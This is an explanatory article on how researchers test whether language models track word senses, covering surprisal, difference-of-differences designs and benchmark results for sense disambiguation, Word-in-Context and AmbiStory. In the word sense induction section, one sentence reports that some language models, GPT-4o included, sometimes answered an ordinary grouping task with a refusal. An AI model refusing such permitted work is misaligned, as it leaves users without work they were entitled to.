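# Polysemy and metaphor in language models: do their probabilities follow the sense of a word?

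## Word senses and what it means for a model to follow them

Polysemy means that one word form has several related senses. For example, "cold" describes the temperature of a thing in "The soup was cold", the temperature of the surroundings in "The morning was cold", and unfriendliness in "His reply was cold". English speakers pick the right sense without effort, and mostly without noticing the others.

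A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. It learns from large amounts of writing in which nobody has marked the senses of words. Its predictions may still come to depend on senses, because the sense of a word affects what people write after it. For example, a person with cold soup heats it, while a person who has sent a cold reply may have to apologise. Sense tracking is this dependence of a model's predictions on the sense a word has in its context, beyond what the word's form and the neighbouring words predict separately. The second half of this definition is the harder part to test. The word "soup" makes "heated" likely whatever adjective follows it, so a model can predict "heated" correctly without using "cold".

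### Senses and kinds of use

A sense is one of the meanings of a word form. Linguists distinguish polysemy, in which one form has related senses, from homonymy, in which the senses are unrelated, as when "bank" means a riverside or a financial firm. Haber and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy*, survey the research on both. They cite an estimate that 40% of frequent English words are polysemous, and another that only about 4% of English words are homonyms. The line between the two is vague because speakers disagree about which senses are related, and nobody can say how far back to trace a word's history to decide. The evidence that Haber and Poesio collect suggests that pairs of senses range from nearly identical to completely unrelated. Researchers still dispute whether the mind stores senses as separate entries.

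The number of senses a word has also depends on the dictionary. The Oxford Advanced American Dictionary's entry for *cold* has one sense for cold hands, rooms and weather, a second for food and drink, and a third for unfriendly people. Merriam-Webster groups cold weather with a draughty attic, under temperatures uncomfortable for humans, and lists cooled bath water and unheated food separately. A test in which a model chooses among dictionary senses therefore depends on how the dictionary divides them.

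For experiments, it is often more useful to sort the uses of a word. A literal use takes the word in its basic, usually physical sense, as in "cold soup". An environmental use applies it to surroundings such as weather or a room, as in "a cold morning". This use is also physical, but a morning is not an object with its own temperature, and people respond to a cold one by dressing warmly, whereas they would heat cold soup. Linguists make a similar distinction when they classify temperature words. A metaphorical use applies the word to something that resembles what the word basically describes, or that speakers compare to it, as in "a cold reply".

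"Cold" meaning "unfriendly" is a conventional metaphor. Speakers have used it for so long that dictionaries list it as one of the word's senses. The "mouth" of a river, an example from Haber and Poesio, came about in the same way. A novel metaphor such as "a refrigerated apology" has no dictionary entry, so readers have to work out its meaning on the spot. This distinction affects what counts as evidence that a model follows a word's sense. Training data may contain many uses of phrases like "cold stare" and "cold reception", and a model can reproduce the text that usually follows them, but there is no comparable supply of examples for "refrigerated apology".

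### How a model arrives at its probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, explains how they get from text to a prediction. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. The number only identifies the token, so token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. The model uses the number to look up a vector, a list of numbers that training has adjusted. Every occurrence of "cold" starts from the same vector, whatever its sense.

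What does such a vector contain? For older models, which give each word a single fixed vector and leave it there, Svozil cites a result by Arora and collaborators: under certain assumptions the vector is roughly an average of one hypothetical vector per sense, weighted by how often each sense occurs. Applied to "cold", that would be

v(cold) ≈ p₁·v(cold, of objects) + p₂·v(cold, of surroundings) + p₃·v(cold, of people), with p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1.

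If something similar holds for the starting vectors of a transformer, the commonest sense has a head start before any context arrives.

The layers then bring the context in. At each position a mechanism called attention computes how much weight to give to each of the positions available to it, and adds a weighted sum of information from them to the vector there. Further calculations transform the result and pass it to the next layer. The list of numbers that represents one token at one layer is its hidden state. After the last layer the model turns the hidden state at the current position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

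p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v).

This is the distribution over the next token.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, traced this process in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They wrote a paragraph that contains "bank" four times, twice for the financial firm and twice for the riverside. They used a statistical method to split the hidden states into components, which human annotators had labelled by looking at the texts that activate them most. At the start, all four occurrences had identical components, with labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B". Some layers later, the first riverside "bank", which follows the words "sitting on the grassy", had strong components for water, crouching and open areas, while the first financial one had components for departments and investment.

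The result was different for the last "bank" in the paragraph, where the financial components were among the strongest in GPT-2 even though the word meant a riverside. A reader learns that meaning from the words that come next, "of earth holding the river in place". Liu and Han point out that this result is expected. GPT-2 works from left to right, so the hidden state at a word can draw only on that word and the words before it, and the phrase just before this "bank" was about counters and vaults.

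A left-to-right model cannot use a clue that comes after a word when it processes that word. It can combine the two at the clue or later, but the hidden state at the word does not change. This limits which sentences can serve as a test. The clue "reply" comes before "cold" in "His reply was cold" but after it in "a cold reply". *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) lists "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" among its experimental sentences. The two are identical up to and including "pen", so any left-to-right model must have the same hidden state at that word in both.

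Other models, called masked models, learn by filling in gaps and use the words on both sides. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) compared the two types on "may" and "must". "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation or a conclusion about where Alex is. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each sense into a prototype and assigned each new occurrence to the nearer one. On isolated sentences with "must", from film subtitles and parliamentary debates, the masked model RoBERTa scored 90%. The left-to-right models GPT-2 and Pythia scored 44% and 50%, although Pythia has about sixty times as many parameters as RoBERTa. Başar and colleagues attribute the gap to clues that follow the modal verb, such as the "be" in "must be". The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate that cause, but the explanation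 is consistent with the fact that left-to-right models cannot use later words when they process "must".

### Measuring a prediction, and the distance between two

The usual measure of how unexpected a word is to a model is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the word w in its context c:

S(w | c) = −log p(w | c).

A word that the model predicts with certainty has a surprisal of zero, and less probable words have higher surprisal. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

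Surprisal concerns one word. The KL divergence compares whole distributions. If P and Q are a model's predictions in two contexts, the divergence of P from Q is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_w P(w) · log( P(w) / Q(w) ).

The divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as P puts more probability on words that are unlikely under Q. Swapping P and Q usually gives a different number.

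The sentences "The soup was cold, so he" and "His reply was cold, so he" use the same words after the subject. In this example, only three words can follow each sentence, and the probabilities are invented.

| Next word | After the soup sentence (P) | After the reply sentence (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| heated | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| dressed | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| apologised | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The surprisal of "heated" is 0.51 nats after the soup and 2.30 nats after the reply. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is

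0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.08 + 0.33 − 0.21 ≈ 1.20 nats.

In the other direction it comes to 1.37 nats.

Both measures use only the model's output. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models learn certain grammatical dependencies, warns that surprisal may not directly reflect a model's internal representations. Researchers can study those representations with probes, activation patching and ablation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as the sense of a word, from hidden states. As Svozil notes, a successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. Ablation switches off part of the network, such as a layer, to see what depends on it.

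### The difference of differences

A model that ignored "cold" could produce these two distributions from the nouns alone, because people heat soup and apologise for replies. The divergence of 1.20 nats is therefore not good evidence that the model has distinguished two senses of "cold". The same objection applies to any experiment that changes the sense of a word by changing the words around it.

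The stricter comparison varies the adjective as well as the noun. Choose a neutral word, such as "long", that has nothing to do with temperature or friendliness. For a noun n and a continuation w, the effect of "cold" is the change in log probability when "cold" takes the place of "long":

Δ(n, w) = log p(w | n, cold) − log p(w | n, long).

Then compare this effect in the two contexts. The difference of differences for "heated" is

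D(heated) = Δ(soup, heated) − Δ(reply, heated)
= ( log p(heated | soup, cold) − log p(heated | soup, long) ) − ( log p(heated | reply, cold) − log p(heated | reply, long) ).

If "cold" only adds its own associations to those of the noun, its effect should be about the same in both sentences and D should be near zero. If the model tracks the sense of "cold", the word raises the probability of "heated" more when it describes soup than when it describes a reply, so D(heated) is positive, while D(apologised) is negative.

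Two imaginary models show what this adds. The probabilities of "heated" are again invented, and after "cold" they are those of the first table.

| | soup, long | soup, cold | reply, long | reply, cold | D(heated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 nats |

In model A, "cold" doubles the probability of "heated" whether it describes soup or a reply, even though a reply can't be heated. In model B, it triples the probability for soup and leaves it unchanged for a reply. The KL divergence between the two "cold" sentences is 1.20 nats in both models, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

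Because probabilities must sum to one, a large rise for "apologised" after the reply lowers the probability of "heated" there, even if "cold" contributes only general associations. This effect is the same for every continuation, so subtracting D(apologised) from D(heated) removes it. "The soup was long" is also an odd sentence, which may affect the predictions in ways unrelated to "cold", so it is sensible to repeat the test with several neutral words.

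The design comes from research on grammar. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) studied sentences such as "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", where "what" goes with a missing object after "devoured". It used four versions of each sentence, with and without "what" and with the object missing or present. It measured how much "what" changed surprisal when the object was missing and when it was present, then took the difference between the two changes. The result was reliably positive in two recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, and exactly zero in a model that predicts each word from only the four words before it. This baseline is worth copying because if a model too simple to represent the relation also gets a high score, something is wrong with the sentences. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies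 in RNN Language Models?* (Wilcox, Levy and Futrell, 2019) gives the formula, calls it the "difference of differences", and gives about 4 bits as a typical value for simple sentences.

Nearly all of a single score can also come from just one of the two differences it combines, so *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports them separately. In model B, all of D(heated) comes from the soup difference, because "cold" has an effect after soup but none after a reply. D(heated) therefore shows that the model restricts the temperature sense to soup, but not whether it captures the unfriendly sense at all. Testing that requires Δ(reply, apologised).

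A claim that an effect differs between two contexts needs a direct test of that difference, even when the effect is significant in one context and not in the other. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish, found that surprisal reliably predicted how long readers look at a word, but found no reliable effect on when children learn it. In one direct comparison, the difference between the two effects was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.43).

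### Rival explanations

The difference of differences removes the separate effects of "soup" and "cold" on the prediction, but not their effect as a familiar pair. Many experiments on word senses use less controlled designs. Four rival explanations come up often.

A model that always assumes a word's most common sense will be right most of the time, so it can appear to distinguish senses without doing so. In mainly written American English, "must" expresses obligation or a related notion in about 84% of cases. When Başar and colleagues gave GPT-2 isolated sentences, it scored 99% on that sense and 8% on the other. On a different set of test items, each with a preceding sentence written to make the sense clear, it scored 97% on both. Tests are therefore more informative when they use the rarer sense. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) directly measures a model's preference among senses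 before any context is given. The model in that study put 93% of its probability for "run" on fast movement on foot. The researchers then calculated how far a context sentence shifted the distribution towards a chosen sense, such as running a business. Across a larger set of words and senses, the shift towards the chosen sense was significant in all but 7.75% of cases. The frequency of the continuations also affects their probabilities, and "heated" and "apologised" are not equally common, so a fair comparison uses the same word in different contexts.

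Topic words nearby are harder to exclude, because they are usually what tells a human reader the sense. Scott and colleagues pair "The car trunk holds luggage" with "The tree trunk grows tall". A model may predict differently after the two trunks because it has just processed "car" or "tree". They also kept only pairs for which the predictions already diverged by more than a set threshold, so a large divergence is partly a product of the selection. Their control varied the order of the words, as in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and left the topic the same. Liu and Han's components give an idea of what topic looks like inside a network. One that they labelled financial became active around "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", so it followed the subject of the passage and not the sense of one word. A sentence can set topic and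 sense against each other: "Over a bowl of soup he read her reply, and it was cold." (Even here a careful reader may hesitate, which is a reason to check such items with people first.)

A model can complete a fixed phrase because it has seen the whole phrase in training. After "She got cold", the word "feet" is likely because "cold feet" is an expression, and the prediction need not depend on any sense of "cold". Researchers can control for this by comparing the phrase with an ordinary use of the same words. *Light or Full Verb?* (2026) does this for verbs in three languages. It compares set combinations in which the verb has little meaning of its own, like "take a walk", with matched sentences in which the same verb has its full meaning, and its statistical analysis accounts for differences between the verbs, the objects and the surrounding sentences. For "cold", combinations such as "cold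 soup" and "cold reply" need a similar check against less common ones, such as "cold lentils" and "a cold postscript".

Word overlap between question and answer affects tests in which a model chooses a definition. For example, Merriam-Webster defines the food sense of "cold" as "served without heating". If the question is which sense the word has in "The soup was served cold", the right answer repeats "served", and a model could choose it by matching that word. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes more generally that surface features independent of meaning influence the probabilities models give to tokens, so one definition may score higher merely because of its wording. A careful test rewords the definitions so that none repeats words from the sentence. It also scores them without the sentence, to check which definition already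 scores highest.

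## Choosing a dictionary sense: the benchmark results of 2025 and 2026

The most direct way to test whether a model can tell a word's senses apart is to show it a sentence and a list of definitions and ask which definition fits. This task is word sense disambiguation. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, give the example "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking". The target word is "building", and the candidate senses come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English that divides meanings very finely. In shortened form they are:

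1. a structure with a roof and walls that stands in one place
2. the act of constructing something
3. the business of repairing or constructing such structures
4. the people in a building

The right answer is the first, since neither an activity nor a group of people has parts that crack overhead.

A program can get many items right without reading the sentence, by always choosing each word's most frequent sense in SemCor, an older collection of texts in which people labelled word senses by hand. This method scores 65.2% on the main test set that Meconi and colleagues used, so a score of 70% is only slightly better than ignoring the context. The smallest model in the study, Llama 3.2 1B, did worse than this method, scoring 56.3%.

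### GPT-4o, a specialised system and a human expert

The main test set has 4,917 items. The best of the 16 models was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 83.2% when the prompt included three solved examples. ConSeC, a system trained specifically for this task, scored 83.0%, and the difference is not statistically significant.

The two systems differed in which items they got right. On 370 items from 42 subject areas, GPT-4o scored 76.8% and ConSeC 56.6%. GPT-4o also scored much higher on a set of especially hard items (45.6% to 7.4%), but that comparison is unfair to ConSeC because the set consists of items that earlier specialised systems had got wrong. ConSeC scored higher on the rest of the main test set, with 88.5% against 85.0%.

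These test sets are public, so GPT-4o may have seen the answers in training. To check this, Meconi and colleagues made a new test set by labelling 5,549 words in news sentences. GPT-4o scored 84.3% on it, slightly more than on the public sets, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score.

On a random sample of 400 items, a human expert scored 91.25% and GPT-4o scored 82.5%. The researchers sorted the mistakes into serious ones and borderline ones, where WordNet's senses are hard to tell apart. GPT-4o made 25 serious mistakes and the expert made 2. In one of GPT-4o's serious mistakes, the text described a stranger lost in thought who "started to cross the street" just as a van roared through the intersection. The model chose the sense of "start" that means to jump in surprise. The words "to cross the street" rule that sense out, but the van may have caused the mistake, since a roaring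 van can make people jump.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did better when they used their own words. Given a word in a sentence, they wrote a dictionary-style definition, explained the word freely, and wrote three new sentences using it in the same sense. On items from the main test set, an expert accepted 90% of GPT-4o's definitions and 96% of its explanations. Llama's explanations had a 98% acceptance rate on the news sentences.

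These figures are not directly comparable with the 82.5% for choosing a definition. A model can explain a word in its own words without separating the intended sense from its nearest neighbours in WordNet, and the researchers counted definitions as correct even if they were too specific. Writing new sentences is arguably a stricter test, because the word has to fit a different context. GPT-4o kept the right sense in 93% of cases, although in about a third of all cases at least one new sentence closely followed the pattern of the original. In one failure, the intended sense of "ringer" was a person who rings church bells, but GPT-4o used the word for chess grandmasters sitting around a board.

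### Better models and better labels

By the summer of 2026 the best score had risen to 95.6%, but part of the gain came from correcting the answers in the test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) presents lexEN, a corrected version of the test set that Meconi and colleagues used, and SenseBench, which runs models on lexEN and ranks them. Five of the seven authors work for Glite, a company that is building an English dictionary for language learners. A sixth was one of the experts who reviewed the labels.

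Having experts check all 4,917 items would have been expensive, so the researchers used models to find suspicious labels. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and the 363 items whose labels at least six of them disagreed with went to review. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each of these items, without seeing the old label or knowing which sense any model had chosen. However, the interface highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the models had proposed, which may have influenced the lexicographers' choices.

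If two of the three lexicographers agreed on a sense, it became the label. This rule changed 211 labels. Another 56 items were removed, 27 because at least two lexicographers found no answerable question and 29 because all three chose differently. In one corrected item, American companies bought stakes in "auctioned fields". The old label was the sense for land cleared of trees, but the lexicographers chose the sense for land with something valuable underneath, such as oil. One removed item was a wish that political leaders were "mute", a word for which WordNet offered only the sense of being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness.

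The researchers tested 57 models on the remaining 4,861 items. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9%. The differences between these three are not statistically significant after a correction for making three comparisons, although the one between GPT-5.5 and Gemini would be significant by itself (p = 0.03). At the other end of the published ranking, Microsoft's small Phi 4 Mini scored 64.0%, close to the 61.6% achieved by always choosing the most frequent sense.

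Philippov and colleagues measured the effect of the labels by scoring the same answers against the original 2017 labels, a 2022 revision that Meconi and colleagues also used, and lexEN.

| System | 2017 labels | 2022 labels | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% |
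| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% |

GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% in 2026, 12.4 points higher than GPT-4o's 83.2% in 2025. The table shows that 3.8 of those points come from the corrected labels. Most of the other 8.6 come from better models. Dropping 56 items that GPT-5.5 had disputed accounts for up to about one point, and a richer prompt, with surrounding sentences, synonyms and examples, accounts for about one more.

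The correction method could also favour language models. Reviewers saw only items on which GPT-5.5's answer differed from the label, so any wrong label that matched its answer stayed in place. Claude Fable 5, released after the items were selected, still gained 3.3 points, which suggests that the corrections do not merely reproduce GPT-5.5's answers. On the 4,554 unreviewed items, models from five other families all differed from the label only 16 times. However, models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their agreement cannot replace an expert check of a random sample, which the researchers have not yet done.

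Meconi and colleagues marked the expert who scored 91.25% against the 2022 labels, which include the mistakes that lexEN corrects. The 95.6% score therefore doesn't show that models now beat that expert.

Mistaken labels had also lowered the accuracy of the specialised systems. ConSeC and two similar systems learn from SemCor, so Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 of its labelled words, which changed 21% of the labels. Retraining on the new labels, with no other change, raised ConSeC's score from 82.3% to 87.6% on the 2022 test labels. The gains came from words used in a sense other than the first one in WordNet, which lists senses by frequency. Accuracy on those words rose by 12 to 18 points across the three systems, while accuracy on first senses fell slightly. The systems appear to have learned from the old labels to choose the most common sense too often.

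### When experts disagree about the answer

The three lexicographers often disagreed with one another. Philippov and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Here P_o is the share of pairs of reviewers who chose the same answer, averaged over the items, and P_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the 363 reviewed items, pairs of lexicographers agreed about 54.4% of the time, and the chance level was about 1.4%, so

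κ ≈ (0.544 − 0.014) / (1 − 0.014) ≈ 0.537.

This is usually considered moderate agreement. All three experts chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the items. The chance level is low because the calculation treats the senses of all the words as possible answers to every item. Counting only the senses offered for each item lowers kappa to 0.43. Experts would presumably agree more often on a random sample, since models had selected these items as doubtful.

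One item came from a court ruling that there was "no evidence" that passion had driven a jury. Two of the three lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", a basis for believing something. The third chose the legal sense because the context was a court ruling. Both choices are reasonable, and many readers would not notice that the word could be read in two ways.

As expected, merging such senses raised agreement. Kappa rose from 0.537 to 0.740 with the broader senses of Glite's own dictionary. On the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 87.0%.

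Some of that increase is automatic, because merging senses can make a wrong answer right but never a right answer wrong. To allow for this, the researchers merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. That raised the leading models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points, compared with 19 to 22 points for Glite's groups. About half of the improvement therefore comes from merging the particular senses that models confuse. Glite's grouping is a commercial product of the company behind the study, but three public groupings also raised both measures, with accuracies of 78% to 81% on the hard items and kappas between 0.575 and 0.683. Broader senses make the test easier for simple methods too. On the full test set, Glite's grouping raises the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent sense from 61.6% to 76.6%, while GPT-5.5 reaches 98.7% with the same grouping.

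The researchers also compared models directly with the lexicographers, using a pairwise version of kappa. With WordNet's fine senses, models agreed with the lexicographers significantly less than the lexicographers agreed with one another (0.55 against 0.60). With Glite's broader senses, both figures were about 0.81. A test with one right answer per item cannot represent the remaining disagreement well. An alternative is to ask people how plausible each sense is, as researchers have done with short stories.

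### What a correct choice leaves open

A preference for common senses cannot explain the leading scores. On lexEN, the most frequent sense is wrong for 38.4% of the items, but GPT-5.5 gets only 4.4% of all items wrong. Even if all its mistakes were on items with less frequent senses, it would still get 88.5% of those items right. Similarly, WordNet's first sense is wrong for all 370 items from 42 subject areas, yet GPT-4o scored 76.8% on them.

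The order of the options matters more for small models. When Meconi and colleagues shuffled the definitions, Llama 3.2 1B's score fell from 56.3% to 40.4%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 82.3% to 81.3%. Philippov and colleagues did the same with five leading configurations, which lost 0.23 points on average. The score for always choosing the first option would have fallen from 61.6% to 25.2%.

Topic words are harder to rule out. In the item about auctioned fields, "companies" and "stakes" have more to do with valuable resources than with land cleared of trees. A model given the definitions could choose the one closest in topic to the sentence, without working out what "fields" refers to. In ordinary text the topic usually fits the sense, so this shortcut would often give the right answer.

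Still, topic matching alone probably can't produce a score of 95%, because many of WordNet's senses share a topic. One lexEN item describes church bells "calling the faithful to evensong". The reviewers changed its label from the sense of "call" used for calling a meeting to the sense used for telling people to come. Both senses concern gatherings, but one of the lexicographers explained that the first takes a meeting as its grammatical object and the second takes people. All three leading models chose the same sense as the lexicographers. The overall score doesn't separate out such items, so it doesn't show how well the models do on them as a group.

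The list of senses also helps the model, which does not have to remember a word's senses or notice that the right one is missing, as it was for "mute". In *RoDEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) object more generally that most studies use a single task and measures designed for classifiers. They propose four new measures for language models.

Answering a question about a word's sense is also different from predicting the next word. The highest scores come from models that reason at length before they answer, so a model might work out the sense of "cold" when asked about it without using that sense when it continues a text. Reasoning is not essential to a high score, since Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 92.4% without it and 93.4% with it. Even without reasoning, though, choosing the right definition is not direct evidence that a model tracks the sense when it predicts the next word.

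### Comparing and grouping uses without a list

The Word-in-Context task gives a model two sentences containing the same word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both. It usually provides no definitions. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this requires a different skill from choosing a sense, because the model also has to decide how much two uses must differ to count as different meanings. For example, people may treat two uses of "club" as the same because both refer to an organised group, while a model separates a social club from a club as a decision-making body.

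Zhou and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families, all much weaker than the leaders on SenseBench. They used 20 words with clearly distinct senses, and in half of the sentence pairs the word had the same sense in both sentences. When the models explained their reasoning first, they chose the right sense of a word in one sentence 92.7% of the time on average. They did worse at judging whether the senses in a pair matched, getting 78.5% right without a list of senses and 84.9% with one.

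Part of the remaining gap arises because a comparison depends on two sentences. A model that identifies each sense correctly 92.7% of the time will get both right about 86% of the time if its mistakes are independent. On the same assumption, the larger Llama model, which scored 97.0% on single sentences, should get both right about 94% of the time, and it judged 95.3% of pairs correctly. The smaller Mistral model scored 89.2% on single sentences, which would give about 80% for two, but it judged only 61.5% of pairs correctly. When the researchers had it choose a sense for each sentence separately and compared the two choices themselves, they judged 82.3% of pairs correctly. This model could identify the senses but did not use them reliably in a comparison. The evidence for a separate skill is therefore much stronger for the smaller models.

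Most of the models' mistakes were to answer "different" when the correct answer was "same". Depending on the prompt, they answered "different" for 61% to 69% of the pairs, although it was correct for only half. Labels were also a problem in a second test, based on WordNet's fine-grained senses, where people re-examined 140 apparent mistakes and judged the model to be right in 76 of them.

In word sense induction, a system sorts uses of a word into groups, one for each sense, without being told how many senses there are. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, built a test from SemCor that keeps the natural mix of words with one sense and words with several. They scored each system on whether the uses it grouped together shared a sense and whether uses with the same sense ended up together. No system that worked without a dictionary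 beat the rule of putting all uses of a word in one group.

This rule does well partly because many words in ordinary text have only one sense, or nearly always appear in the same one, and a system that splits their uses into several senses loses points. PolyLM, a small model designed to learn word senses, scored 73.0 out of 100, while Llama 3.3 70B, which received the uses in a prompt, scored 64.2. Some failures had little to do with meaning. Mosolova and colleagues report that the Llama models stopped following the task after about 300 examples, and that all the language models, including GPT-4o, sometimes responded with a refusal or a request for a list of senses. Using Wiktionary, the free online dictionary, improved on the previous best system by 3.3%. The study does not cover the models that lead SenseBench, which may do better.

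Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, argues that choosing dictionary senses is still useful as a diagnostic of what models know about words. Early researchers, starting with Warren Weaver in a 1949 memorandum, saw the task as a step in machine translation. Some people have suggested that it is obsolete because language models can translate without a separate step for choosing senses. Meconi and colleagues, including Navigli, cite translation studies in which language models had particular trouble with infrequent senses. A translation can go wrong for many reasons, and a sense benchmark can help show whether the model mistook the meaning of a particular word.

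## Stories in which the clue lies in other sentences

In tests of dictionary senses, only one answer counts as right, and the words that settle it are usually in the same sentence as the target word. *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) instead uses 1,899 stories of four or five sentences, each containing a word that could have either of two senses in its own sentence. The surrounding sentences contain clues to the likelier sense. People rated how plausible each sense was, and the researchers compared the models' ratings with people's ratings.

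### One setup, three stories

In one of the stories, Alice and Jeremy grow exotic fruit in their garden. The supply dwindles, "so they went out for a date". The date could be a meeting or a palm fruit. In one ending, there are none to pick, so they have to visit a large supermarket in the nearby town. This ending favours the fruit sense. In the other, they choose a Hawaiian restaurant with a long dessert menu, which favours the meeting sense. Both versions begin with the same four sentences, and a third version consists of those four sentences alone.

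There are 633 such setups. Crowdworkers wrote the ambiguous sentences, using words from a collection of puns, and GPT-4o wrote three introductory sentences for each. Crowdworkers then wrote the endings. With three stories per setup and two senses per story, there are 3,798 combinations to rate. At least five people rated each one, giving 19,049 ratings in all, on this scale:

1. The sense is not plausible at all.
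2. It is conceivable but less plausible than others.
3. It is one of several similarly plausible senses.
4. It is the most plausible sense, but others are conceivable.
5. It is the only plausible sense.

Adding an ending changed a sense's average rating by about 0.80 points, and swapping one ending for the other changed it by about 1.18. These averages cover a wide range, because some endings made clear which sense was meant and others, which the researchers deliberately kept, had almost no effect.

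The instructions for raters give an example in which a single sentence settles the sense of a word. A painter sets up an easel in the town square, where he "always draws a crowd", which could mean that he attracts people or that he sketches them. The final sentence mentions how realistic his painting of a flower looked. The reader has to infer from this that he was not sketching the crowd, and the recommended rating for "attract" is 5. "Painting" is more closely associated with sketching than with attracting, so a model that relied on such associations would move towards the wrong sense.

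The design makes word association less useful. The people who wrote the endings were told to avoid words closely associated with the intended sense. Both endings also follow the same setup, so associations within the setup cannot explain why a rating changes from one ending to the other. In an ordinary test sentence, by contrast, "deposit" next to "bank" may be enough to show which sense is meant.

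Graded ratings suit stories that leave both senses open. In one, Emma has had a long, overwhelming week and finally decides to do something about it: "She took three shots that day." The story has no ending, and every rater gave the sense "a small drink of liquor" a 3. If the test allowed only one right answer, its designers would have to choose a sense arbitrarily or drop the story.

### Where people disagree

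Most stories did not produce such agreement. Gehring and Roth measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Here D_o is the average squared difference between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average expected if ratings were assigned to items by chance. Alpha was 0.506, so the average squared difference between people's ratings of the same item was about half what chance would produce. Islam and Erana (2026) examined extreme disagreement in *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, a paper from a later competition on the same stories. In 17% to 18% of the combinations they examined, at least one person had rated a sense impossible and another had rated it the only plausible one.

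Rare senses caused some of the disagreement. When a story without an ending described hotel blankets as "pretty lousy", every rater gave "very bad" a 5. The sense "infested with lice" got only 2s and 3s, although lice are a reasonable worry with hotel blankets. Across the dataset, how common a sense is had a small but significant correlation with how plausible people found it. A model that leans towards common senses may therefore match people's ratings partly because people lean the same way.

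Closely related senses caused a different problem. Gehring and Roth call their target words homonyms, but some of the pairs are a literal and a figurative use of one word. For "drooling", most raters gave a 5 both to letting saliva run and to being envious, though a 5 is supposed to rule out every other sense. The raters saw only one definition at a time and may have thought of the two as one meaning. The test is therefore better suited to unrelated senses than to the related senses of a polysemous word.

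### How closely the models matched people

The researchers used two measures. Spearman's ρ compares the order of a model's ratings with the order of the average human ratings. If R(x) and R(y) are the ranks of the items in the two lists, then

ρ = cov(R(x), R(y)) / (σ_R(x) · σ_R(y)).

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The other measure is a lenient form of accuracy. It counts a prediction as right if it lies within one standard deviation of the human average, or within one point if the standard deviation is less than one. In an example from Islam and Erana, five people give ratings of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. The average is 3, so predictions of 2, 3 and 4 count as right, although nobody chose 2 or 3. Predictions of 1 and 5 count as wrong, even though three of the five people gave those ratings.

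These are the results for models that received the instructions without solved examples:

| | Spearman's ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 4 | undefined | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.382 | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.462 | 66.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.606 | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.726 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.756 | 75.5% |
| o3 | 0.753 | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.740 | 79.0% |
| Best human raters | 0.834 | 89.2% |

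Mistral was hardly more accurate than answering 4 every time. With four solved examples, DeepSeek-V3 rose to 0.767 and 81.6%, the best result in the study, while GPT-4o did slightly worse than without them. Each person was compared with the others who rated the same items, and the human figures average the best scorer from each group, so they reflect very good raters rather than typical ones.

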